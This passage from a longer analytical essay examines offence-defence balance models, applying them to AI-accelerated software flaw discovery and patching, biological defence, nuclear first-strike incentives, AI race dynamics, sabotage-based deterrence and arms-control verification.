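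At low levels of investment, the attacker benefits from places the defender has covered thinly, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call gap exploitation. At high levels, the defender covers everything, which they call defensive saturation. They suggest that France was in the first phase in 1940. Its chain of border forts, the Maginot Line, did not extend along the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and the German army exploited the gap. With twice the resources on both sides, France would plausibly have done better.

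Software works similarly in their second model. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use and that the software's developers and users don't know about. The software has N flaws, each side finds some of them at random, and one unit of effort yields one expected discovery. An attacker's find becomes a zero-day only if the defender has missed it, so the expected number is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

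If there are ten flaws and the defender invests D units of effort, an attacker needs 10 / (10 − D) units to expect one zero-day. The attacker needs 1.1 units when the defender invests one, 2 when the defender invests five, and 10 when the defender invests nine. R, the defender's effort divided by the attacker's, therefore rises from 0.9 to 2.5 and then falls back to 0.9. If the defender invests more than nine units, even an attacker who finds every flaw can expect less than one zero-day on average.

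A simplified case turns this into probabilities. Suppose there are ten flaws, and each side finds each flaw independently with probability p. The attacker holds a particular flaw that the defender missed with probability p(1 − p), so the chance of holding at least one is

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10

This comes to 61 per cent at p = 0.1, 94 per cent at 0.5, 61 per cent again at 0.9 and 9.5 per cent at 0.99. Better tools for everyone help the attacker until p reaches 0.5 and the defender after that, but a defender who starts at p = 0.1 ends up better off only once p passes 0.9.

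A large program also has far more than ten flaws. With 1,000 flaws, the attacker's chance at p = 0.99 is still above 99.99 per cent, and lowering it to 10 per cent would require a p of about 0.9999. But an attacker often needs more than one zero-day. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, used four. The two sides may also find the same flaws, particularly if they use the same AI models, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such overlap favours the defender. If both sides find exactly the same flaws, the attacker has none left to exploit.

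### When saturation never comes

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that are together sufficient for growth to favour attack first and defence later:

- Full coverage of a point by the defender stops the attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker has much better coverage than the defender of at least one point.
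- The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and achieves something if it gets through anywhere.

They argue that missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose an attacker fires A missiles at a warship, which fires D interceptors, shared equally among the incoming missiles. Each interceptor hits its target with probability P, and each missile that survives hits the ship with probability Q. The expected number of hits is

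E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If both sides double their stocks, the ratio of interceptors to missiles stays the same and the expected number of hits doubles. Suppose each interceptor has a 70% chance of stopping its missile, and every missile that gets through hits the ship. Ten missiles against 20 interceptors then produce an average of 0.9 hits, while 100 missiles against 200 interceptors produce nine. To keep the average below one against 100 missiles, the ship would need about 400 interceptors, so ten times as many missiles require twenty times as many interceptors. Hits would stop rising if there were enough interceptors to form a solid wall around the ship, but well before that point they would get in one another's way and endanger friendly forces. Drone swarms look similar, except that defending drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, so Garfinkel and Dafoe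 think saturation is plausible there, though far from certain.

The software model depends on two assumptions that are easy to miss. One is that programmers add no new flaws while the search goes on. The other is that a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it, whereas in practice somebody still has to write a repair, called a patch, and every user has to install it. The simplified case can include this. Let f be the share of the defender's discoveries that are repaired on users' machines before an attacker can use them. The chance for each flaw becomes p(1 − fp), and with ten flaws the attacker holds at least one usable flaw with these probabilities:

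| Share of found flaws fixed in time (f) | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61% | 94% | 61% | 9.5% |
| 90 per cent | 61% | 96% | 85% | 68% |
| Half | 63% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The attacker's chance peaks at p = 1/(2f). If defenders fix half or less of what they find, p never passes that peak, so every improvement in the tools that both sides use helps the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe's long-run optimism therefore depends on repair at least as much as on discovery.

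### AI and software flaws in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, AI systems working on their own found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them in the final of a competition run by DARPA, the American military research agency. The discovery of flaws in real software then became much faster. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so that they could search their own code for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within weeks Anthropic and these partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model.

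Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. The model rated 6,202 of its findings as serious, meaning high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and judged 91 per cent to be real flaws and 62 per cent to be serious. By late May, Anthropic had told maintainers about roughly 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

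The gap between finding and fixing flaws was still there in November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, with 217 marked as fixed. Since September the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, objects that part of the criticism misreads Anthropic's figures, and that the ledger omits what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair in their own products. Anthropic's totals in May also included many findings that nobody had yet checked or passed on, so dividing 217 by 37,966 probably makes the rate of repair look much worse than it is. But even on a generous reading, many known flaws remain in software that people are using.

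Repair is much faster where there are staff to do it. Companies that used an Anthropic tool on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers, patched more than a thousand in one month, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. By contrast, unpaid volunteers do most of the security work on the JavaScript code behind many websites. The team that catalogues flaws in that code stopped work for almost three weeks in the autumn so that its members could rest, according to Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*. No emergency occurred, and September was still the team's busiest month on record.

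A backlog can grow quickly in these conditions. Suppose a team receives ten valid reports a week and can fix twelve. If AI triples the number of reports, the backlog grows by 18 a week, or more than 900 a year. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models this mathematically, and in the model an overloaded team also gets worse at telling urgent flaws from trivial ones. Fewer reports arrive once the tools have used up the stock of old flaws, but they keep coming as fast as programmers introduce new ones. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) adds that more attackers may target a flaw the longer it stays open. Neither model shows how large the effect is for a real organisation, and Faghani did not fit the numbers to real data.

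Users then have to install the patch. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm disabled computers in British hospitals through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. AI can help write patches faster, but it does less to help a hospital that can't restart its machines during the day or a factory whose operators are afraid to update a controller.

### What attackers have done with it

Attackers took longer to show results. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool to attack about thirty organisations, succeeding in a few cases, with AI doing most of the work. Yet according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), software companies were issuing patches at record rates in September 2026, but there was no comparable rise in attacks. Experts still had not seen one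 at the start of November.

Three weeks later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had changed its assessment. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had observed this rise since September. Attackers were using security-testing programs in which AI agents search an organisation's network for a way in. They ran these programs using cheap open models or access bought from unauthorised resellers. The agents work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little. They were exploiting familiar weaknesses, such as a forgotten key or an unprotected connection, that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC said that standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

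That is good news about the known attacks, but the NCSC can only describe attacks that somebody noticed. It adds that the current tools are noisy and easy to detect, and a stealthier attack using an unknown flaw would be less likely to appear in its sample. A week later the agency warned of another large step in AI capabilities. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two models had solved the hardest simulated network that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, although the institute had planted no flaw in it.

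The attacks of autumn 2026 used weaknesses that defenders could have known about all along, so they are closer to the bottom row of the table than to the zero-day model. In that row, AI makes it easier for attackers to search for weaknesses, and too few defenders act on what they know. The NCSC's David Chismon explains why defenders can't simply use AI in the same way. An attacking program gets a clear signal when it succeeds, and a failed attempt has almost no consequences. It is often unclear whether a defending program has made anything safer, and because it works on live systems, a bad patch can shut down the service it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to approve each step and answer for it. Chismon expects this to favour attackers in the short term, until researchers make automated defence safe enough to trust.

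### Getting ahead of the attackers

If general progress helps attackers for a while, defenders gain most by getting it first. In the simplified case where defenders fix everything they find, the attacker's chance is 61 per cent when both sides start at p = 0.1. If only the defender's p rises to 0.9, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. It returns to 61 per cent when the attacker also reaches 0.9, unless the defender has improved again. The benefit of a head start therefore lasts only if defenders keep searching and repair what they find.

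Anthropic's programme is an attempt at this, and *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) describes its extension to about 150 more organisations in June. Anthropic expected other companies to develop models of similar ability soon, so time was short. It also had to choose whom to protect first. Large software makers are a sensible choice because one repair to a widely used product protects all of its customers, but a small project with two volunteers may matter as much and be less able to use the access. Such a project needs help with sorting reports as well as a better search tool. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which staff reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Paying maintainers would probably help more than either sorting reports for them or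 giving them a better search tool.

**Coordinated disclosure** gives the developer time to repair a flaw before the public learns of it. By convention, whoever finds the flaw publishes it after 90 days or about 45 days after a patch appears, whichever comes first. This worked reasonably well while turning a hint into an attack took skill and time. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents now turn public clues into attacks. In an open-source project, the patch is itself a clue, because anyone can read the changed code and work out what the flaw was. If he is right, a long embargo protects users less than it appears to, and once a patch is released, attackers can try to exploit the flaw before users install it.

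Madhavapeddy proposes patching and releasing faster, and the NCSC wants organisations to install urgent fixes within hours. Testing patches is slow, but an organisation that skips it and installs every update immediately will sometimes break its own systems. It therefore makes sense to install updates immediately on internet-facing machines that are easy to restore first, and to be more careful with the equipment that runs a power station.

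Some protections work even when nobody knows which flaw an attacker will use. A second login step can make a stolen password useless. Disconnecting a system from the internet protects it from remote attack however many flaws it has, and dividing a network into separate parts stops an intruder in one office from reaching the rest. In Faghani's simulations of a network with a few highly connected hubs, weakening the links between systems by 60 per cent reduced the damage, doubling repair capacity reduced it much more, and doing both worked best. (The paper's abstract ranks separation above repair in such networks, but its results show the opposite.) Separation may still be more realistic for organisations that can't repair systems quickly.

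### Why biological defence is slower

A software patch costs almost nothing to copy, and the same file repairs every machine that runs the program. A vaccine, by contrast, has to go through trials, factories and refrigerated transport, and then somebody has to inject it into each person who agrees to have it. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public in January 2020, but no country authorised a fully tested vaccine until Britain did in December. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. AI could have shortened the design stage by a few days at most, and nearly all the delay came later.

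In that time a contagious disease can spread widely. If infections double every five days and nobody changes their behaviour, one case becomes about a million in 100 days. A defender who is twice as good at designing countermeasures gains little if manufacturing and delivery take as long as before. The saturation condition also looks doubtful, because nobody can list every pathogen that might infect people, let alone prepare a vaccine for each, whereas a program contains a finite number of flaws. Even the first condition may fail, since many vaccines reduce illness without stopping transmission.

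Disclosure is also less useful in biology than in software. A company that learns of a flaw in its browser can repair it for every user, but nobody can quickly immunize the human population against a more dangerous virus. Publishing a new way to make a virus more dangerous may therefore help attackers for years. Disclosure did work for the gaps in DNA screening that Wittmann and colleagues found, because the screening software could be repaired.

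Equal progress in biological design on both sides is unlikely to cancel out, because the attacker needs one design that works, while the defender also has to manufacture a design and deliver it to several billion people. A biological attack is still not easy. An attacker needs the skills and materials that Aum Shinrikyo lacked, and can't test a pathogen on a population in advance as a hacker can test a program on a copy of Windows.

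This makes protection that doesn't depend on identifying the threat more valuable in biology than in computing. Ventilation, air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light and well-fitting respirators all work against airborne infections, including ones nobody has seen before. Governments can install or stockpile them before an outbreak, and cleaner air also prevents ordinary flu, so the money isn't wasted if no attack comes. These measures don't stop diseases that spread through food or insects, and someone has to pay to equip millions of buildings.

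### Does the balance ever change for long?

Maxwell Tabarrok argued in an essay that the offence-defence balance rarely changes, which gives reason to doubt that AI could defeat humanity by inventing overwhelming weapons. His evidence included a graph of the share of the world's population killed in conflicts over several centuries, which shows no clear long-run trend despite enormous changes in weapons. He suggested that the balance tends to hold because other states soon copy a new weapon, so its inventor has to worry about becoming a target and has a strong incentive to develop a defence.

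Cullen O'Keefe replied in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* that death rates don't measure the balance between offence and defence. Offence-defence theory predicts more wars when attack is easy, but longer ones when defence is strong, as in the First World War, and either can kill a lot of people. Control of territory might be a better measure, and four countries now hold about 30 per cent of the world's land, far more than any four groups could have held 100,000 years ago. O'Keefe also notes that the worst conflicts have become deadlier since 1600. A reader answered that this may only reflect larger wars. The reader estimated that the English Civil War killed about 4.5 per cent of the population but added little to the global total, whereas the world wars involved much of the planet at once.

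Tabarrok's mechanism is more convincing than his graph, at least for conflicts between states. It also applies to software, since a government that keeps a Windows flaw secret for its spies usually runs Windows in its own offices. It applies much less to an attacker with nothing to defend. O'Keefe makes this point about AI systems, which might use a weapon that harms living things but not machines. It is equally true of the apocalyptic residual, who don't care whether anyone retaliates.

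O'Keefe's best objection is that an average over centuries is a poor guide to the risk in any particular decade. Many societies have disappeared because a neighbour briefly had a large advantage. The vulnerable world hypothesis likewise requires only that attack be easy enough for long enough to cause one devastation. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is therefore less reassuring than it seems. Defence may win once both sides have invested enough, but people have to survive until then. O'Keefe also points out that an attacker who expects its advantage to be brief has a reason to use it quickly.

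## When striking or moving first pays

A government that prefers peace may still attack if waiting looks riskier. This is the problem in a Type-2a vulnerability, where the few actors able to devastate civilisation also have incentives to do it. Bostrom points out that a handful of nuclear states would be no great worry if only one in a million leaders would order a first strike. The danger arises when an ordinary leader would order one, for example because the other side might be about to strike.

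### How fear can start a nuclear war

Suppose a government in a crisis is deciding whether to attack a nuclear rival. If it strikes first, the rival hits back with whatever weapons it has left and does damage s. If it waits, there is a probability q that the rival attacks and does damage L. If neither attacks, nobody loses anything. Striking costs s for certain and waiting costs qL on average, so a government that counts only its own losses will strike when

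qL > s

If L is 100 and a first strike would destroy nearly all of the rival's weapons, s might be 10, and striking is worthwhile once the chance of an attack passes 10 per cent. If most of the weapons would survive, s might be 90, and the government would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that an attack was coming.

When the threshold is low, each side's fear increases the other's. Suppose s is 10 for both sides, and each thinks there is a 6 per cent chance that the other is planning an attack and a separate 5 per cent chance that it will misread a signal and panic. Together these come to nearly 11 per cent, so striking pays. Each side also knows that the other can make the same calculation, which raises q much further. If s were 90, the same suspicions would not bring either side close to attacking.

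A state raises its rival's s by ensuring that enough of its own weapons would survive an attack to hit back, known as a second-strike capability. A small share of a large arsenal can be enough, since 50 surviving warheads could destroy 50 cities. According to Bostrom, nuclear strategists widely believe that both superpowers had a reasonably secure second-strike capability by the mid-1960s. Before then, American war plans favored striking first in a crisis much more.

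Missile submarines did the most to reduce the incentive to strike first, because no attacker could expect to find them all. The United States for a time kept nuclear bombers in the air around the clock, but this was very expensive and made accidents more likely. Hardened silos protected land-based missiles, but a side with enough of these missiles to feel safe might also have enough to destroy the other side's. In 1985 the Soviet Union deployed missiles on road-mobile launchers, which are harder to hit.

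These methods relied on physical facts that nobody had chosen, and Bostrom imagines how three of them could have been different. If submarines were easy to track, an attacker could sink them at the start of a war. If warheads were more fragile, so that one nuclear explosion wrecked other warheads over a much wider area, silos would offer far less protection. If launches were very hard to detect, a government could not fire its own missiles before the attack arrived. With all three changes, securing a second strike might have been impossible, and s would have been low for both sides.

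Bostrom also imagines a technology that makes land or raw materials so valuable that conquest is profitable. If an attack brings a gain g, striking is worthwhile when qL > s − g. Once g exceeds s, a government has a reason to attack even a rival it knows to be harmless.

### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the classic account of how states that want only to keep what they have can still frighten one another into war. The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also seize Germany's colonies and trade, whatever Britain intended.

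Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell forces meant for attack from forces meant for defence. Together, these two variables give four possible worlds, which he illustrates with nuclear forces.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Forces look alike** | Most dangerous: both sides rely on vulnerable missiles aimed at each other | States threaten each other somewhat, but can be safe together: land-based missiles that are hard to destroy |
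| **Forces look different** | Aggression is possible, but others get warning: missile submarines that the enemy can find | Safest: missile submarines that nobody can find |

Submarine missiles do well on both variables. They are hard to destroy, and they are little use for finding and sinking other submarines, so one side can build more without endangering the other's ability to retaliate. A government could show that it had no plans for a first strike by giving up anti-submarine weapons. Jervis sees problems with this, because a navy needs to study how to hunt submarines to know whether its own are safe, and it may need to protect merchant ships from submarines in a conventional war.

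Under nuclear deterrence, a defence can also make a first strike more attractive. A missile shield over a city does this by reducing the damage its owner would suffer in retaliation, which lowers s. A shield over a missile field has the opposite effect because it protects the ability to retaliate. Some arms controllers therefore opposed shields over cities and favoured shields over missile fields.

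Putting several warheads on one missile can also be destabilising. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker aims two warheads at each silo it targets. Each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires everything destroys 48 missiles and has none left, while the rival has 52. With three warheads per missile, the attacker can destroy about 96 missiles by firing 67, which leaves it with 33 and the rival with about four.

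Beliefs about whether moving first pays matter as much as the weapons. In 1914 trenches and machine guns gave defence the advantage, but Europe's armies thought that whoever moved first would gain an overwhelming advantage, so they rushed to mobilise. Jervis argues that states would have had no reason to hurry if they had understood how strong defence was. The navies understood that mines, submarines and coastal forts made attack difficult, and they began the war by preparing to defend themselves. Mistaken beliefs can also help keep the peace. Jervis thinks the 1950s would have been more dangerous if leaders had realised how vulnerable their bombers and missiles were.

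### Is the middle worse than the extreme?

Jervis's argument suggests that states are worse off the more technology favours attack. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe dispute this in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*. In their model, states do best when defence is very strong, worst when attack has a moderate advantage or none, and somewhat better than that when attack is very strong.

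In the simplest version, two equal states each have resources of 1 a year, spend a share a on arms and value next year at d times this year. In peace, they split disputed issues worth v. In a war, the loser gets nothing from then on. The winner takes all of v, gains g a year from the conquered land, pays c a year for the damage and never needs an army again. If w is the attacker's chance of winning, attacking a peaceful rival pays when

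w × [v − c + d(1 + g)] > d(1 − a) + v/2

For example, take d = 0.9, v = 0.2, c = 0.3 and g = 0.5. If each state spends a tenth of its resources on arms, attacking is worthwhile only when the chance of winning exceeds 73 per cent. If each spends three tenths, the threshold falls to 58 per cent, because a state that spends more on arms in peacetime has less to lose by going to war.

When defence is very strong, a small army is enough to deter an attack. As attack gets easier, deterrence requires more and more arms. Extra arms improve the odds most when attackers and defenders are evenly matched, so wars are largest and longest then. Once attack is very strong, war is likely but short, and the winner unites the territory and can disband most of its forces. Bressler and colleagues give the example of Japan, where warlords fought for more than a century. New weapons and better organisation then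 let three of them in turn conquer and unify the country, which stayed at peace for the next two and a half centuries.

This argument works well for conquest with swords and siege engines, but poorly for nuclear weapons. The benefit of a very large offensive advantage depends on quick wars doing little damage, whereas a nuclear first strike could be over in an hour and kill tens of millions of people. The model also averages over winners and losers, so it can show a gain even when the losing state is destroyed. Bressler and colleagues advise caution because leaders have often started wars that they wrongly expected to be short. They add that states can get the same benefits without a war by joining a federation.

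### From striking to racing

Fear of a rival can also make a government rush to build something dangerous. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project had found a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that settling the question would take another ten years. Its leaders might still have gone ahead, for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Bostrom classes this as a Type-2a vulnerability in which devastation is possible but not certain, and everyone else shares the risk.

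*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race to develop powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level p between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus p, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability p and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

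Suppose nobody knows who is ahead, so every team chooses the same p and wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth pe, so it gains εpe/μ. It also loses ε/n, because it would have won 1/n of the time anyway and those wins are now less safe. The gain and the loss balance when

p = μ / (en)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With five teams, full enmity and μ = 2, p is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The table gives the chance of disaster at μ = 2 under different assumptions about what the teams know.

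| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity and fewer teams make the race safer in this model but, surprisingly, information about who is ahead makes it more dangerous. A team that learns it is only just ahead cuts its precautions to stay there, while a team that doesn't know its position has no such reason to cut them. But the teams in this model cannot negotiate. Real governments would need information about each other to reach an agreement, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

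The model also assumes that a disaster is no worse than losing to the most hated rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption for two states that each choose to race or pause on the way to superintelligence. In their model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers.

In a simple example, two states each choose whether to race for AI or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0, and losing control of the AI is worth −C to both. A state that pauses puts safety first but can still win. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If only one races, it has an 80 per cent chance.

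| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Race** | 0.68 − 0.12C | 0.425 − 0.15C |
| **Pause** | 0.5 | 0.2 − 0.12C |

If C is below 1.5, racing is better whatever the rival does, and if C is above 7.5, pausing is. In between, each state does best by matching the other. A government that thinks loss of control is five times as bad as victory is good could therefore still race because it expects its rival to race.

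Roussel and colleagues call these three situations preemption, safe harmony and trust. In a fourth, subversion, the leading state pauses and the one behind races to catch up. They argue that perceived C is rising, citing open letters and opinion polls. Polls are weak evidence here, since what matters is how a few national leaders perceive C. But if those leaders are in the middle range, a pause requires only that each believes the other will keep to it, which is much easier to achieve than changing what they want.

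### Would a lead in AI be decisive?

How hard states race also depends on what they think a winner could do to a loser. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first to build sufficiently advanced AI will be able to overpower everyone else. On this view, AI systems will eventually do most AI research, so the leader's systems will improve fastest and even a small lead will keep growing. The leader could then strike first with s close to zero, because it could use AI to disable a rival's nuclear forces, perhaps by cyberattack, and to build missile defences good enough to stop any remaining weapons.

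Each of these steps is doubtful. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* notes that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025 and could probably steal a leading model. Even a brilliant weapon design has to go through procurement offices and factories. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports the political scientist James Fearon's argument that nuclear states could use countermeasures to protect their forces even against superintelligence. An attacker would have to defeat submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at nearly the same moment, without having rehearsed the attack against the real enemy.

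A decisive lead therefore looks less likely than its advocates suggest, at least while the leading states remain close in capability. But a rival could attack just because it believes such a lead is coming. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) warns that a government that expected an American lead to threaten its survival might go to war to prevent it, even at the risk of a nuclear exchange. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a rival would attack, since many officials regard superintelligence as science fiction and bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be extraordinarily reckless. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

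It isn't clear that China is racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find little sign of it in China's public statements and actions, and think much of the talk of a race comes from the American technology industry. The US government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. But if American leaders act as though China is racing, China may decide that it must race too.

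### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that states would act to stop a rival from pulling ahead in AI. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state would hold back from an aggressive bid for sole dominance because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, covertly at first and with physical attacks on data centres as a last resort.

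MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence is stable when neither side can destroy the other's forces, while MAIM requires that each side can destroy the other's AI projects. Each side therefore has to keep asking whether to strike now. The strike model applies again, with q as the chance that the rival gains a decisive lead, L as the loss from living under that lead, and s as the loss from carrying out sabotage, including any retaliation. An untraceable cyberattack has a low s, so states might use it early and often. A missile strike on a nuclear power has a very high s, so the threat is hard to believe until the rival's lead is nearly certain, by which time a strike may be too late.

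Wildeford and Delaney make several such objections. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so there is no obvious moment to act. Outsiders may not detect a project or be able to judge how capable it is, and a developer can rebuild a sabotaged data centre or move the work elsewhere. The threat of retaliation could also deter the saboteur. A 2018 American nuclear policy document left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

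A defender of MAIM replied that states could agree on a clear line, such as thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. That process would probably take months, which would give rivals time to notice and disrupt it. This line is clearer than "superintelligence", but AI already does a growing share of AI research, so an inspector would have to decide when the research had become fully automated.

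Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, prefer deterrence to racing but think it could deteriorate. If AI projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles remains, which they consider dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it is better to add rules that stabilise deterrence. They are probably right that states will consider sabotage, but a stable peace is much less certain, because the easier attacks may not work and the effective ones could start a war.

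### Making it safer to wait

The most reliable way to remove the incentive to strike first is to make a first strike fail. Governments can do this without trusting each other, by putting missiles on submarines or mobile launchers. They should be more careful with early warning, because a state that relies on it to launch its missiles before they are hit has only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real. Warning is safest when the weapons would survive an attack anyway and leaders can wait for confirmation. Communication links also help leaders judge whether an alarm is real. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line so that each could explain a frightening event before the other acted on it.

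Limits on particular weapons can keep each side's forces able to survive a first strike. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted missile defences for thirty years, until the United States withdrew. A later treaty, START II, would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, but it never came into force. A comparable limit for AI would require humans to make launch decisions. Rendall and colleagues warn that automation leaves less time to think in a crisis, and that a weaker state that is losing ground may be tempted to adopt it.

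Binding agreements are harder to make because, as Jervis observed, leaders cannot commit their successors. Patell and Guest find this problem especially severe for AI. Breaking a promise might seriously hurt a state today but barely affect it once AI has made it vastly richer and stronger, and new leaders may want different things. They suggest that the United States could make public commitments, build respect for other countries' sovereignty into its AI systems, or take steps that would make it very difficult to threaten a rival's survival. None of these would reassure a government that was certain of both an American lead and American hostility. Most governments would be unsure of both, so partial reassurance could be enough to keep q below the point where attacking becomes worthwhile. Any treaty would also need a way to check compliance.

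A state can do some useful things alone. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, since an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too. For the same reason, Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing methods for keeping AI under control.

Policing individuals does little against this kind of danger. Better surveillance might catch a terrorist or an officer who tries to launch a missile without orders, but in a Type-2a vulnerability the government that runs the police gives the orders. Screening for violent or apocalyptic motives would also miss the problem, because a cautious president who wants to protect the country could pass and still decide to strike first.

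## Whether an agreement can be checked

Two governments can both want to end an arms race and still fail to agree, because neither will stop unless it can check that the other has stopped too. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so foreign inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites, where they could also spy. The two sides disagreed about the number of inspections, among other things. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven, as Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspections.

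### Enough access to catch cheating, but no more

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this conflict between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control. The world spent about 2.2 per cent of its output on armed forces in 2016, although rivals could in principle negotiate the same outcome without paying for the weapons. Fear of cheating, the usual explanation for why they don't, is incomplete because a state can show that it isn't cheating by letting the other side inspect it. Something must therefore make inspection unacceptable.

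In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. In each period, an attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the monitoring state detects it with probability τ. S is everything the two states save by having a deal, which is also the most that the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is what the other state gains from being armed, compared with being caught and punished. If both care about the next period almost as much as this one, cheating doesn't pay when

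[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward that a state that cheats can expect to lose, either because the attempt succeeds and everyone notices the new weapon, or because it fails and the other side detects it. If S = 10, G = 50 and k = 1, the chance of detection must be at least a third when an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success per period, and about 88 per cent when the chance of success is 20 per cent. A weapon that a state can build quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

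Sometimes spies and satellites can detect cheating well enough to deter it, and the states can do without inspections. Otherwise the state that might arm has to open up enough to deter cheating, but not so much that its rival would prefer to use what it learns to attack or to build better-aimed weapons. If deterring cheating takes more openness than is safe, no deal is possible. In the model, inspections that revealed only whether a state was complying would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the state could keep opening up until cheating was almost sure to be noticed.

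The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what the states agree to limit. Checking a ban on producing fissile material requires access to a few large plants, while checking a ban on making weapons from it could require access to many military bases, since the work is small in scale, quick and easy to disguise as testing conventional explosives. The severity also depends on the state. A country with a free press and privately owned plants has fewer secrets for inspectors to stumble on than one where the army owns the plants and the government hides the condition of the economy.

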